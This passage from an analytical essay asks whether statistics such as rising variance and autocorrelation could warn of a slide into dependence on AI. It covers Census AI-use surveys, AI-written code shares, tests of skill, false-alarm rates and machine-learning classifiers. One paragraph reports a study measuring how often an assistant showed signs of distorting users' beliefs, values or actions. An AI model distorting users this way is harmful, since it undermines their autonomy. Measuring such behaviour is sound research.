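A defender of slowing-down warnings can reply that plans matter only through the slow quantities they affect. For example, people lose the ability to assess claims gradually, as they stop practising, rather than when a memo is issued. As that ability declines, it may recover more slowly from each disturbance.

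Krugman's condition supports this reply, because expectations don't determine the outcome when adjustment is slow enough. However, in his model, moving is equally easy in both directions, whereas an insurer can dismiss its assessors in a month but needs years to train new ones. Expectations might therefore be able to push an industry into delegation but not bring it back.

Battu's model of adaptive capacity suggests that slow quantities can still reveal the effects of a sudden decision. In the model, if a mandate took a firm from no AI to an AI use of 0.5 in one day, not far short of the fold, its staff would recover about four times as slowly from then on. Tests could detect this only after the decision, as a single step, so they could warn managers against a second mandate but not the first. If the first mandate took the firm straight past the fold, tests would show capacity falling, and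 the firm would have some time to reverse course before its staff had lost too much.

The reply is also stronger for countries than for firms. When Grimalda raised his point about expectations, the researchers he was reviewing answered that slower forces also affected their car market, such as gradually tightening emissions rules. Licensing rules for insurers and the length of training courses could similarly slow delegation, even if boards change their minds quickly.

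### A warning that people read

Insurers would react to a forecast of their own collapse, whereas yeast does not. Suppose a ministry announces that the industry is close to a point beyond which it will delegate everything. If some insurers start to protect their training programmes, the collapse may not come, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Others may read the announcement as news about what their rivals will do, and dismiss their own assessors first. Inside Krugman's overlap, those dismissals could be enough to start the rush.

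In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast. But several forecasts may be correct. In Brock and Durlauf's model with the stronger imitation, and with no private advantage to AI, a forecast that 7 per cent of people will delegate comes true if everyone believes it, and so does a forecast of 93 per cent. With the weaker imitation, only a forecast of 50 per cent does. The ministry therefore has the most power over the outcome when there are two stable states to worry about.

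Publishing a warning also makes it hard to learn whether the method behind it works. In January 2016, Guttal and colleagues reported that variability had recently risen strongly in the NASDAQ and German indices, and wrote that a continued rise could indicate a coming crisis. Neither market had a crash like that of 2008 in the next three years. Hardly anyone would credit the paper with preventing one, but if a finance ministry had issued the same warning and banks had cut their lending in response, nobody could have told whether the warning was false or had prevented a crash.

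Measurement would also change behaviour. An insurer that knows a regulator will publish its recovery times has a reason to make its staff practise without AI before each test. Some of the improvement would be real, because practice preserves skill, but some might come from sending the best assessors to the test. Unannounced tests would make it harder to choose who is tested but would also remove part of the incentive to practise.

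## Which measure of human influence would slow down

Anyone arranging tests, announced or not, first has to decide what to measure. This problem doesn't arise in the valley picture because its ball can move along only one line. In a society, shocks disturb many quantities at once, and near a fold, recovery usually slows in only one combination of them.

A system approaching a tipping point can behave like a ball in a long trough with steep sides. The slope along the trough flattens, but the sides stay as steep as before. A ball pushed along the trough takes longer and longer to return, while a ball pushed up the side rolls back as quickly as ever. An analyst who records only the ball's sideways position will get no warning, however long the record is.

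### A collapse that most measures missed

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this problem in a published model in which a predator eats adult prey but not juveniles. The forcing is the predator's death rate, and when it passes about 0.553, the predator population collapses through a fold.

The researchers raised the death rate in small steps and added weak random shocks. At each step they calculated the statistics over 50,000 units of time, so a shortage of data could not have hidden a warning. The relative variation in the number of predators, the animals about to disappear, did not rise, and neither did the variation in adult prey. Juveniles showed a warning, but only when random shocks reached them independently of the other groups. When shocks hit only the adults, or hit all three groups together as bad weather might,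 no group showed a warning. The autocorrelations even fell as the collapse approached.

This is because the slow direction in this model consists almost entirely of changes in the number of juveniles. Shocks to the adults cause oscillations in other directions, and these die out faster as the collapse approaches.

Boerlijst and colleagues point out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the older fish. In the claims office, trainees might correspond to the juveniles. If the office took longer to fill its trainee places, a manager who counted only experienced assessors would miss the slowing.

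They also found silent collapses in a larger model where the animals differ in body size. They don't know how common such cases are, but they expect warnings to weaken as the number of variables grows, which is discouraging for anyone studying a whole society.

### Skill and delegation near the skilled state

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring measures of skill. They do not calculate which variable slows down in their model, but it follows from their equations. Take the skilled state, where people have full skill and delegate nothing, and disturb it slightly. Let d be the small share of tasks that people now delegate and h the small shortfall in their skill. Leaving out products of small numbers and the tiny constant ε,

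dd/dt = −γ(1 − K)·d

dh/dt = −α·h + β·d

As before, K is AI capability and α is the learning rate, while γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between AI's ability and their own. If a free trial leads people to delegate a few tasks, that disturbance to delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), which falls to zero as K approaches 1. A disturbance to skill fades at the rate α, regardless of K. Skill can therefore show the slowing only to the extent that delegation affects it.

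Once skill's own disturbances have faded, and provided that delegation is the slower variable, the solution is

h = β/(α − γ(1 − K))·d

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from published studies by setting α to 1, and obtained values of β between 0.002 and 0.047. If γ is 0.5 and K is 0.85, the fraction is at most about 0.05. A disturbance that raises delegation by ten percentage points would then lower skill by at most half a point, which few tests could detect.

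Their simulations, however, use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03. With these values the fraction is 0.6 near K = 1, so skill follows delegation quite closely. The problem now is that skill is always slow, and its random shocks are twice as large as those to delegation. The table shows the results of the two equations with these settings and a reading every two time steps. Variances are relative to their values at K = 0.5.

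| AI capability (K) | Autocorrelation of delegation | Variance of delegation | Autocorrelation of skill | Variance of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.95 | 1.8 |

As AI capability rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the variance of delegation more than triples, while that of skill rises by 2 per cent. The autocorrelation of skill is so high throughout that an analyst might mistake it for a warning, but it hardly changes until AI has almost caught up with the experts. In the model, delegation cannot fall below zero and skill cannot exceed 1. These limits make the fluctuations one-sided and change the exact figures, but delegation still slows. If the model is right, delegation is the better measure to monitor.

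Delegation has its own weakness as a measure, since it responds little to shocks when it is near zero. In the full equation, a factor of D(1 − D) multiplies everything that changes delegation, so the same price cut moves it about 25 times less when people delegate 1 per cent of their tasks than when they delegate half. If random shocks come mainly from the price and quality of AI, their effect almost vanishes near zero delegation, and variance may not visibly rise. The simulations avoid this by adding shocks of a fixed size. Autocorrelation would in theory still rise, but measurement errors could easily hide such small movements.

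### The share of firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI since September 2023. Every two weeks it sends the survey to 200,000 businesses out of 1.2 million, and each business takes part once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). At the start, 3.7 per cent had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). EIG, a US think tank, puts the share at 10 per cent in September 2025.

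In November 2025 the bureau changed its question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent. It stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and had reached 24.6 per cent by the first half of October.

The wording changed again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next two weeks, 24.2 per cent of firms said they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

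An analyst who ignored these breaks would mistake a change of wording for a huge shock from which firms never recovered, but analysing each wording separately leaves only about two dozen readings for the second. The published charts could also mislead an analyst, because Willison plots averages of six successive surveys. Neighbouring averages share five of their six readings, so they have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.83 even when the surveys contain pure noise.

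It is also unclear how much delegation the survey captures. An insurer where one person drafts the newsletter with AI counts the same as one that has dismissed all its assessors. According to the National Academies, 57 per cent of firms use AI in only one to three business functions, and 66 per cent use it solely to help people with tasks. The results also depend on weighting. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 per cent of firms used it.

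The share of firms using AI could at best show how stable a situation is in which most firms don't use AI because most others don't, as in Brock and Durlauf's model. A warning would then be about a jump in adoption. Such a jump is not the same as a loss of human influence, because every firm in a country could use AI while its staff remained able to work without it.

Asking firms about their plans may be a better way to forecast adoption. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use matched this by the end of June. The forecast for the first half of 2026, at over 20 per cent, was a little high. Reading small movements in the series has worked less well. After a dip in late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". But use among firms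 with at least 250 employees then rose, under the new wording, from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

### The share of work that AI does or leads

AI companies publish figures that come closer to measuring delegation itself. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of his company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and well over 30 per cent in April 2025. The companies release such figures only occasionally, and they choose when to do so and what counts as code written by AI.

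Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, which is closer to measuring influence than a count of who typed the code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the index at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new rating model could shift the index even if the work stayed the same.

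Near the top of the scale, as in a claims office that has already tipped, fluctuations in such figures would show how stable the new arrangement is. In the equations of Park and colleagues, disturbances to delegation in the dependent state fade at a rate of γK + δ, where δ is the pressure to conform. With their settings and an AI capability of 0.85, delegation has an autocorrelation of 0.16 in the dependent state, compared with 0.86 in the skilled state. The autocorrelation in the dependent state falls further as AI improves.

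OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) provides the most frequent record of this kind, tracking business users weekly from 20 April to 22 November 2026. Their requests to large reasoning models, which are used for harder problems, rose 3.5-fold per active user, doubling about every 17 weeks, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. However, OpenAI released three new model families during this period, so an analyst would have to separate the fluctuations from three abrupt changes in forcing. A request is also not the same as a delegated decision, since an assessor who sends ten requests to check her own work has delegated less than one who sends a single request and accepts the answer.

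The same data allow a rough check on whether better AI leads to more delegation. Across 19 kinds of department, OpenAI compared gains on a benchmark of work tasks with growth in the share of requests sent to its large models. The correlation was 0.34, which is in the expected direction, but with so few departments a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

### How often people overrule AI

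An insurer might delegate the first draft of every decision to an AI and still have assessors who overrule it when it is wrong. The rate at which they overrule it is an ambiguous measure of human influence, because it falls both when the AI makes fewer mistakes and when the assessors catch fewer of them. Suppose the AI makes mistakes in 10 per cent of claims and the assessors catch eight in ten of them, so that they overrule it in 8 per cent of claims. If the AI improves until it errs in only 4 per cent of claims, and the assessors still catch eight in ten of its mistakes, the rate falls to 3.2 per cent. It also falls to 3.2 per cent if the AI doesn't improve and the assessors catch only about a third of its mistakes.

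A firm could separate these cases by planting known errors among the AI's decisions and counting how many the staff catch. Tracked over time, that count would reflect how stable the state is in which people actually check the AI. No public series of this kind seems to exist. The closest evidence that Park and colleagues cite is the share of a coding assistant's suggestions that programmers accepted, which rose from 30 to 34 per cent in six months. The rise could mean that the suggestions improved or that programmers became less careful.

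Researchers have also looked for loss of influence within conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

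These figures concern potential harm to individuals, and nobody has connected them to citizens' influence over institutions. Still, an AI company could turn them into an unusually precise series. If one conversation in a thousand qualified, a weekly sample of 1.5 million would contain 1,500 cases, and chance alone would typically move the count by less than 3 per cent. The company would have to keep the classifying model fixed and record the date of every change to the assistant.

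### Skill without AI

The longest public records of unaided skill come from schools. The average PISA mathematics score was 500 in 2003, 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, the last round that Park and colleagues used. More than half of the fall came between 2018 and 2022, so whatever remains after detrending depends heavily on one event, the pandemic. The tests also normally take place only every three years, and they cover 15-year-olds, who have not yet had jobs in which they could lose skill.

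The frequency of the tests would matter less if national skill recovered slowly enough for each round to measure it partway through its recovery. But the learning rate that Park and colleagues fitted to 15 countries is 0.013, apparently per year. At that rate, even near full skill, a disturbance would take 77 years to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. The autocorrelation between rounds three years apart would be about 0.96 whatever happened to AI.

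Most of the evidence on adults at work compares them before and after AI was introduced, or with and without it. Neither comparison gives a regular series of measurements. An insurer could create one by having its assessors settle a sample of claims without AI every month. It should not expect a clear rise in autocorrelation, given the calculation above. The assessors' level of skill would be more useful, because it shows whether they could take the work back today.

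### Taxes on work

The share of public revenue that comes from work is a rough measure of how much a government depends on labour. This dependence gives citizens influence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken it. The measure also has a much longer record than any other considered here, with annual figures from 1965 in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics*. In recent years, personal income tax and social security contributions have brought in roughly half of all tax revenue in the average member country. In the United States, the Treasury reports every working day on the income and payroll taxes that employers withhold.

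The tax record is long but has flaws. Personal income tax includes tax on dividends and capital gains, and any change in tax law can create a break in the data. If AI raised company profits and governments taxed those profits, the share of tax revenue from work would fall even if workers earned as much as before and voters kept all their influence.

AI has also barely affected this measure so far. When the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months, 95.7 per cent reported no change, Tabarrok notes. Another 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Payrolls, and therefore taxes on them, would change only after firms had changed how they work, and any resulting drop in governments' responsiveness would come later still. Like applications to the college, which held steady until insurers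 began to dismiss their assessors, tax revenue would respond late, so a stable record today is weak evidence that the rest of the chain is stable.

### Combining several series

An analyst who does not know which quantity slows down can look at several together. One method is to find the weighted combination of the series that varies most and track its variance, which is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Near a fold, movement in the slow direction should come to dominate this combination, even if no single series follows that direction exactly. The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues lists this method among its indicators, and *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* is devoted to it.

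In the simulation settings of Park and colleagues, skill varies far more than delegation at first, so the combination consists almost entirely of skill and gives little early warning. Its variance rises by only about 2 per cent as capability increases from 0.5 to 0.85, and by 18 per cent by the time capability reaches 0.95. If the analyst first rescales both series so that they vary equally at a capability of 0.5, the variance more than triples by 0.85. The analyst therefore needs a baseline from a time when the system was far from tipping, but few firms measured skill or delegation before they adopted AI.

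It also fails if shocks rarely push the system in the slow direction. In the predator model, no weighting of the three populations would have given much warning when the shocks hit only the adults. For delegation, the analyst would also need series that cover the same people over the same period. An insurer could collect these by logging which claims its staff delegate and testing the same staff without AI every month. The Census survey, the AI companies' figures and the school tests each cover a different group of people.

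## How much data the statistics need and how they raise false alarms

Suppose the insurer does keep such a log, and its assessors settle a sample of claims without AI every month for several years. The formulas for variance and autocorrelation describe an infinitely long record of a system under constant conditions, but the analyst must estimate both statistics from one short record of an office that is changing.

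Most researchers follow a procedure like the one in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012). As in the study of stock market crashes, the analyst detrends the readings, calculates both statistics in a sliding window and measures their trends with Kendall's tau. Finally, the analyst checks how often chance alone would produce such trends. Every step involves a choice that can hide a real warning or create a false one.

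### Preparing the readings

The readings must be evenly spaced, and closer together than the time the system takes to recover. Filling in missing readings makes the system appear to have memory that it doesn't have. Suppose the office tests its staff only every second month, and an analyst fills each gap with the average of the readings on either side. Even if the scores were pure noise, the completed series would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.67. An office that switched from monthly tests to one every second month would then seem to recover much more slowly than before. The analyst could avoid this by using only every second month's scores throughout, though that discards some data.

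Detrending is harder to get right. In the invented office, the recovery time grows from four months to two years, which should raise the monthly autocorrelation from 0.78 to 0.96 and the variance sixfold. If the analyst subtracts a five-month running average, the autocorrelation of what remains is close to zero at both dates, and the variance grows by only about 4 per cent. The running average follows the slow swings so closely that subtracting it removes them along with the trend. Dakos and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated the overgrazed pasture approaching a real collapse. With their narrowest smoothers, the standard deviation sometimes fell instead of rising.

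A smoother that is too wide leaves some of the trend in the data. Neighbouring readings then have similar values, which can be mistaken for memory. If the leftover trend rises by three standard deviations of the noise over one window, a series with no memory has an autocorrelation of about 0.43. In an office where skill declines faster and faster, autocorrelation could therefore rise just because the smooth curve fits the later years less well.

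Nobody can tell from a single record which slow movements are trend and which are slow recovery. Dakos and colleagues chose a smoother a tenth as wide as the record, then repeated the analysis with many other widths. Comparing the results shows how much they depend on the width, if the analyst reports all of them and not just the one with the steepest rise.

### Trends that arise by chance

Windows are commonly half as long as the record. A shorter window contains too few readings for a reliable estimate, while a longer one mixes early conditions with late ones. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that averaging over a window assumes the system stays roughly the same within it, even though the analyst is looking for evidence that the system is changing.

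Overlap between windows can also cause false alarms. A record of 100 readings has 51 windows of 50 readings, and each window shares 49 readings with the next. One unusual run of readings can therefore push the statistic up or down in dozens of consecutive windows. Kendall's tau compares every pair of windows and measures how often the later one has the higher value, so a single upward drift can produce a high tau.

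Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system in which the autocorrelation happened to rise with a tau of 0.7. If the 51 windows were independent, the textbook formula would put the probability of such a tau below one in a billion. In many further simulations of stable systems, tau spread widely over its whole range instead of clustering around zero. A high tau by itself is therefore weak evidence. Ashwin and colleagues add that it is hard to use a high tau to predict that the system will tip within a given time.

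Analysts usually judge tau against surrogate series. The simplest way to make these is to shuffle the detrended readings into random order. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) did this 10,000 times with data on electric-car adverts. Shuffling removes all memory from the series, so the test shows only how often memoryless noise would produce such a trend. But even a stable claims office has memory, because it takes four months to recover from a few departures. Its slow swings make the estimates wander more than they would in memoryless noise. Doing more shuffles makes the probability more precise but doesn't account for this memory.

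A better surrogate keeps the record's autocorrelation and removes only the change in it over time. Dakos and colleagues fitted a model with constant autocorrelation to the detrended readings, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and counted how many showed a trend in autocorrelation at least as strong as the original's. Another method splits the record into waves of different lengths, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its size, and adds them up again. The resulting series has the same average autocorrelation as the original, but no systematic trend in autocorrelation.

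This test gave mixed results even with 970 readings from a simulated pasture approaching a fold. The rise in autocorrelation was highly significant, but the rise in standard deviation just missed the usual 5 per cent level with the settings that Dakos and colleagues chose. Surrogates of this kind also assume that the shocks have constant strength and constant memory, so a significant trend can come from stronger shocks or a new questionnaire.

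Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. A ministry that tracked twenty unrelated measures of delegation, using a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing was wrong.

### How many readings it takes

The simplest way to avoid overlapping windows is to compare two separate ones. For a stable series with lag-1 autocorrelation f, an estimate from n readings has a standard error of roughly √((1 − f²)/n). Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.5 in the first window and 0.7 in the second. The analyst wants to detect a rise of this size four times out of five, and to raise a false alarm no more than one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Each window then needs

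n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − 0.5²) + (1 − 0.7²)] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 195

readings. The first bracket contains the standard values from the normal distribution for these two error rates. With one reading every two weeks, each window lasts 7.5 years, and the whole record 15. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of AI use began in September 2023, so it would reach this length in September 2038 if the question had never changed.

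The table gives the same calculation for other increases.

| Rise in autocorrelation | Readings per window | Years per window, fortnightly | Years per window, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 860 | 33 | 72 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 195 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 76 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 36 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Large increases are easy to detect, but in a fold most of the increase comes late. The last row is also the least reliable, because the formula is rough for so few readings. Using variance instead does not reduce the number of readings needed. If the shocks stay the same, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the variance by 47 per cent, and detecting that takes about 380 readings per window.

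More frequent tests have limited benefit because readings taken close together mostly repeat one another. Rewriting the formula in terms of the recovery rate shows that precision depends mainly on how many recovery times the window contains. To detect a doubling of the recovery time with the same error rates, each window must last at least 74 times the original recovery time, however often the staff take the test. The claims office would need 25 years per window with continuous testing and 29 years with monthly tests.

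The method therefore suits quantities that recover quickly. If a disturbance to some measure of delegation faded within a week, three years of daily data might be enough. Skills and institutions, which matter most for human influence, recover far more slowly.

### False alarms with no slowing down

Even with enough data, the statistics can raise a false alarm. A survey estimates the share of firms that use AI from a sample, so the estimate differs from the true share by chance. With n firms and a true share p, this sampling error has variance p(1 − p)/n. When the share rises from 3.7 to 10 per cent, as it did in the Census survey's first two years, p(1 − p) rises from 0.036 to 0.09, and the sampling variance grows about 2.5-fold even though no firm has become slower to recover.

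Real fluctuations may also grow. If shocks moved the surveyed share in proportion to D(1 − D), as in the equations of Park and colleagues, the variance of these fluctuations would grow 6.4-fold over the same range. Both effects reverse above 50 per cent, so falling variance could hide a real loss of stability as the share approached 100 per cent.

An analyst can correct for the sampling error by subtracting its expected variance from the measured variance, or by replacing each share p with arcsin(√p), whose sampling variance is nearly the same at every level of p. The analyst can also check autocorrelation, which independent sampling errors lower because they add variance but no correlation between successive measurements. If variance rises while autocorrelation falls, growing measurement error is a plausible explanation.

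That check fails when a survey changes its question. Suppose a new wording raises the reported share by three standard deviations of the noise, and the analyst leaves the jump in the data. As the window slides over the break, it contains more readings from the new level, so variance and autocorrelation rise together. When the break reaches the middle of the window, the variance is 3.25 times its original value, and the autocorrelation of a series without memory has risen from 0 to 0.69. If the record ends there, tau is close to 1 for both statistics. The new wording alone would therefore produce the pattern that textbooks describe as the best evidence of an approaching fold.

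Correlated shocks, such as resignations that come in runs, have the same effect. Suppose an office recovers from independent monthly shocks at a rate that gives its skill an autocorrelation of 0.5. If each month's shock instead has a correlation of 0.4 with the last, the autocorrelation rises to 0.75 and the variance by 50 per cent, even though the office recovers at the same rate. If the shocks stayed independent and slower recovery raised the autocorrelation to 0.75, the variance would rise by 71 per cent. A few years of data would not be enough to tell these cases apart. AI could easily cause correlated shocks, since one company's new model often prompts competitors to release theirs soon after.

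*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals despite having no critical transitions. In such a system, a longer record would only make the false alarm more convincing.

### Error rates on test data

The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues found that most early warnings performed well in most of the case studies it covered. But researchers usually choose cases where they already know a shift occurred, and these provide little evidence of how often the method gives a false alarm.

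To measure both errors, Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three records, one model of a stable system and one model of a system approaching a fold. They generated 500 artificial series from each model and tested how well the trend in variance distinguished the two groups. They also tried a more demanding method, which fits both models to each series and compares the fits. The table gives their results.

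| Record | Readings | Collapses detected at 5% false alarms, by variance | Same, by comparing models | False alarms at 90% detection, by variance | Same, by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the trend in variance did only about as well as sounding the alarm at random in 5 per cent of cases. Comparing models worked much better in most of the tests, because it uses every reading and makes its assumptions explicit.

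The perfect score for the ice core means that the two fitted models produce clearly different series at that length. It doesn't show that the ice age began with a fold. Boettiger and Hastings describe their tests as a best case because every artificial system either was stable or approached a fold at a steady pace, and an analyst of delegation to AI couldn't assume that delegation does one or the other.

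O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the methods on plankton records from nine lakes. They first looked for signs of a critical transition, such as an abrupt shift, two clusters of values and a different path back when conditions improved. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type (plant or animal) qualified. Several lakes had changed abruptly in other ways, and within a single lake the plant plankton could tip while the animal plankton did not. They call these classifications a best guess.

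They then tried different ways of detrending the data and removing seasonal patterns, and kept whichever worked best for the lakes with transitions. Despite this advantage, most indicators did no better than chance. The sliding-window procedure for single series was right in an estimated 29 per cent of cases with yearly data. The best approach combined several series and used a window that grew as new readings arrived. It was right in 71 per cent of cases with yearly data, but the uncertainty range was 47 to 87 per cent, so even this result could be due to chance.

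O'Brien and colleagues also found that the choice of detrending and deseasoning could improve the estimated chance of a correct answer by up to 24 percentage points. Researchers could choose the best settings for the lakes because they knew the lakes' histories, but an analyst of the claims office has no such history and could not know which settings to trust.

### When the assumptions hold

One could object that these tests were unfair because they applied the method where its assumptions fail. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by sorting its cases in advance. It studied the return of COVID-19 in ten countries and regions during the summer of 2020. An outbreak begins when the average number of people infected by each case rises above 1. This is a transcritical bifurcation, the type that Park and colleagues'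 skilled state also undergoes.

Their first group was six places where this number mostly rose slowly and the fluctuations were close to normally distributed, and their second was four places where these assumptions held less well. Using 14-day windows, they scored how well a rising statistic separated the days around an outbreak from earlier days, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

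In the first group, variance scored 0.67 or 0.71, depending on the detrending method. In the second, it scored 0.20 or 0.09, because it tended to fall before an outbreak. An analyst who treated rising variance as a warning there would have done much worse than by guessing. Autocorrelation scored about 0.52 in the first group, which isn't surprising, because with only 14 readings an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.23.

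Even the better scores are modest. The best warning came five days ahead, in Luxembourg, where population testing was exceptionally thorough. Proverbio and colleagues also counted the first few days after an outbreak began as part of the period to detect, so some detections counted as successes came too late to serve as warnings.

*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports a similar failure across European countries, where most indicators fell before the second wave. Its simulations suggest this happened because the second wave built up quickly and the system had too little time to settle after the first. When a firm adopts one AI model after another, the fading effects of the previous model could likewise hide a loss of stability.

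Other researchers are more hopeful about epidemics. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, autocorrelation and lopsidedness in daily data from 24 countries. They think the combination can predict sharp rises in cases, though its reliability differed between waves. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, see increasing evidence that such signals can help when analysts use them alongside epidemic models. But analysts of delegation lack the daily counts and decades of experience with infection models that epidemiologists have.

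### From an alarm to a probability

Climate researchers have better data and models than anyone studying delegation, but they still disagree about what a rising warning statistic means. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Kéfi and colleagues that resilience can fall without a tipping point, and that evidence of a tipping point has to come from outside the warning signals. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) adds that a loss of stability may have little predictive power in a system with many alternative states. This objection also applies to a society, which could divide work between humans and AI in more than one way.

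In a release from AWI, a German polar research institute, Skiba recommends a Bayesian approach, which combines the signal with the probability that researchers gave to a tipping point beforehand. An illustration with invented starting beliefs shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the insurance industry is approaching a fold, and that its test performs as variance did for the simulated population, with 25 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms. After an alarm, the probability is

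(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 36 per cent.

If the test performed as it did for the water fleas, the alarm would be worthless because the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

The Bayesian approach can also include other explanations for an alarm. Suppose the ministry gives a 30 per cent chance to a smooth decline that slows recovery as much as a fold would, and so sets off the alarm equally often. After an alarm, the chance of a fold is then only 19 per cent, and the chance of a smooth decline is 58 per cent. Better statistics would not change the ratio between these two chances, because an alarm is equally likely in both cases. The ministry would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a firm that stayed dependent on AI after the price went back up.

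The ministry learns even less when the alarm stays off. In the first example, the chance of an approaching fold then falls only from 10 to 8 per cent, because the test misses three out of four folds.

Whether a 36 per cent chance justifies action depends on the action's costs and benefits. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that analysts should judge a warning system by the benefits of acting on it minus the costs, and notes that an action with benefits and no costs needs no early warning. Having assessors settle a few claims a month without AI is almost such an action. A ban on automated claims handling would be expensive, so a ministry would want much better evidence first. Boettiger and Hastings similarly criticise the customary 5 per cent limit on false alarms because it implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed catastrophe, when the reverse may be true.

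### What machine learning adds

A neural network can use the whole shape of a record, including patterns that nobody has thought to measure, whereas the standard statistics reduce it to one or two numbers. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on series simulated from randomly generated equations, labelling each series with the type of bifurcation it was approaching, or with none. Such a classifier can indicate what kind of change is coming as well as whether one is near. If it worked reliably, this would help reduce false alarms, because variance and autocorrelation also rise before harmless changes.

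The training simulations have to resemble the real system in how fast the forcing changes, how the shocks behave and what kinds of transition can occur. A network trained only on slow forcing and independent shocks will still produce a probability when the data reflect a software mandate or a changed survey question, even though its training included no examples of either.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier called EWSNet on their lakes, one trained on rescaled data and the other on unscaled data. With monthly data, the unscaled version correctly classified 92 per cent of the series with transitions but only 20 per cent of those without. The scaled version correctly classified 12 per cent of the series with transitions and 77 per cent of those without. The two rates add up to 112 per cent for the unscaled version and 89 per cent for the scaled version, compared with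 100 per cent for a classifier that ignored the data and gave alarms at random.

Despite the high detection rate, an alarm from the unscaled version is therefore weak evidence of a transition. About 15 per cent of the series in the study belonged to systems with transitions. At that rate, an alarm would raise the probability of a transition only from 15 to 17 per cent.

EWSNet's developers recommend training it further on data that resemble the system of interest. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately tested it without this step, and they doubt that the extra training would solve the problem. Anyone who can simulate a lake well enough to train the network already has a model of that lake, and the network might add little to it.

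This difficulty is worse for delegation, because no collapses have been recorded. A research group could train a network on thousands of simulations of the model by Park and colleagues, and the network would probably learn to recognise how skill and delegation behave before people become dependent on AI in the model. Using it to warn a real insurer would mean assuming that the insurer has the same two stable states as the model.

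## What tests on past social and technological transitions have found

Simulating an insurer is a poor substitute for studying a real one, but researchers have searched for critical slowing down in the records of some real cases in which societies abandoned technologies, towns or habits.

A 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues found 887 papers on tipping points and early warnings published since 2004, and kept the 229 that applied a warning statistic to real data. About 12 per cent of those, or roughly 27 papers, came from social science and dealt with financial markets, politics, social behaviour or transport. Across all fields, 67.8 per cent of the 229 papers reported success, 3.4 per cent reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. No social science paper reported failure.

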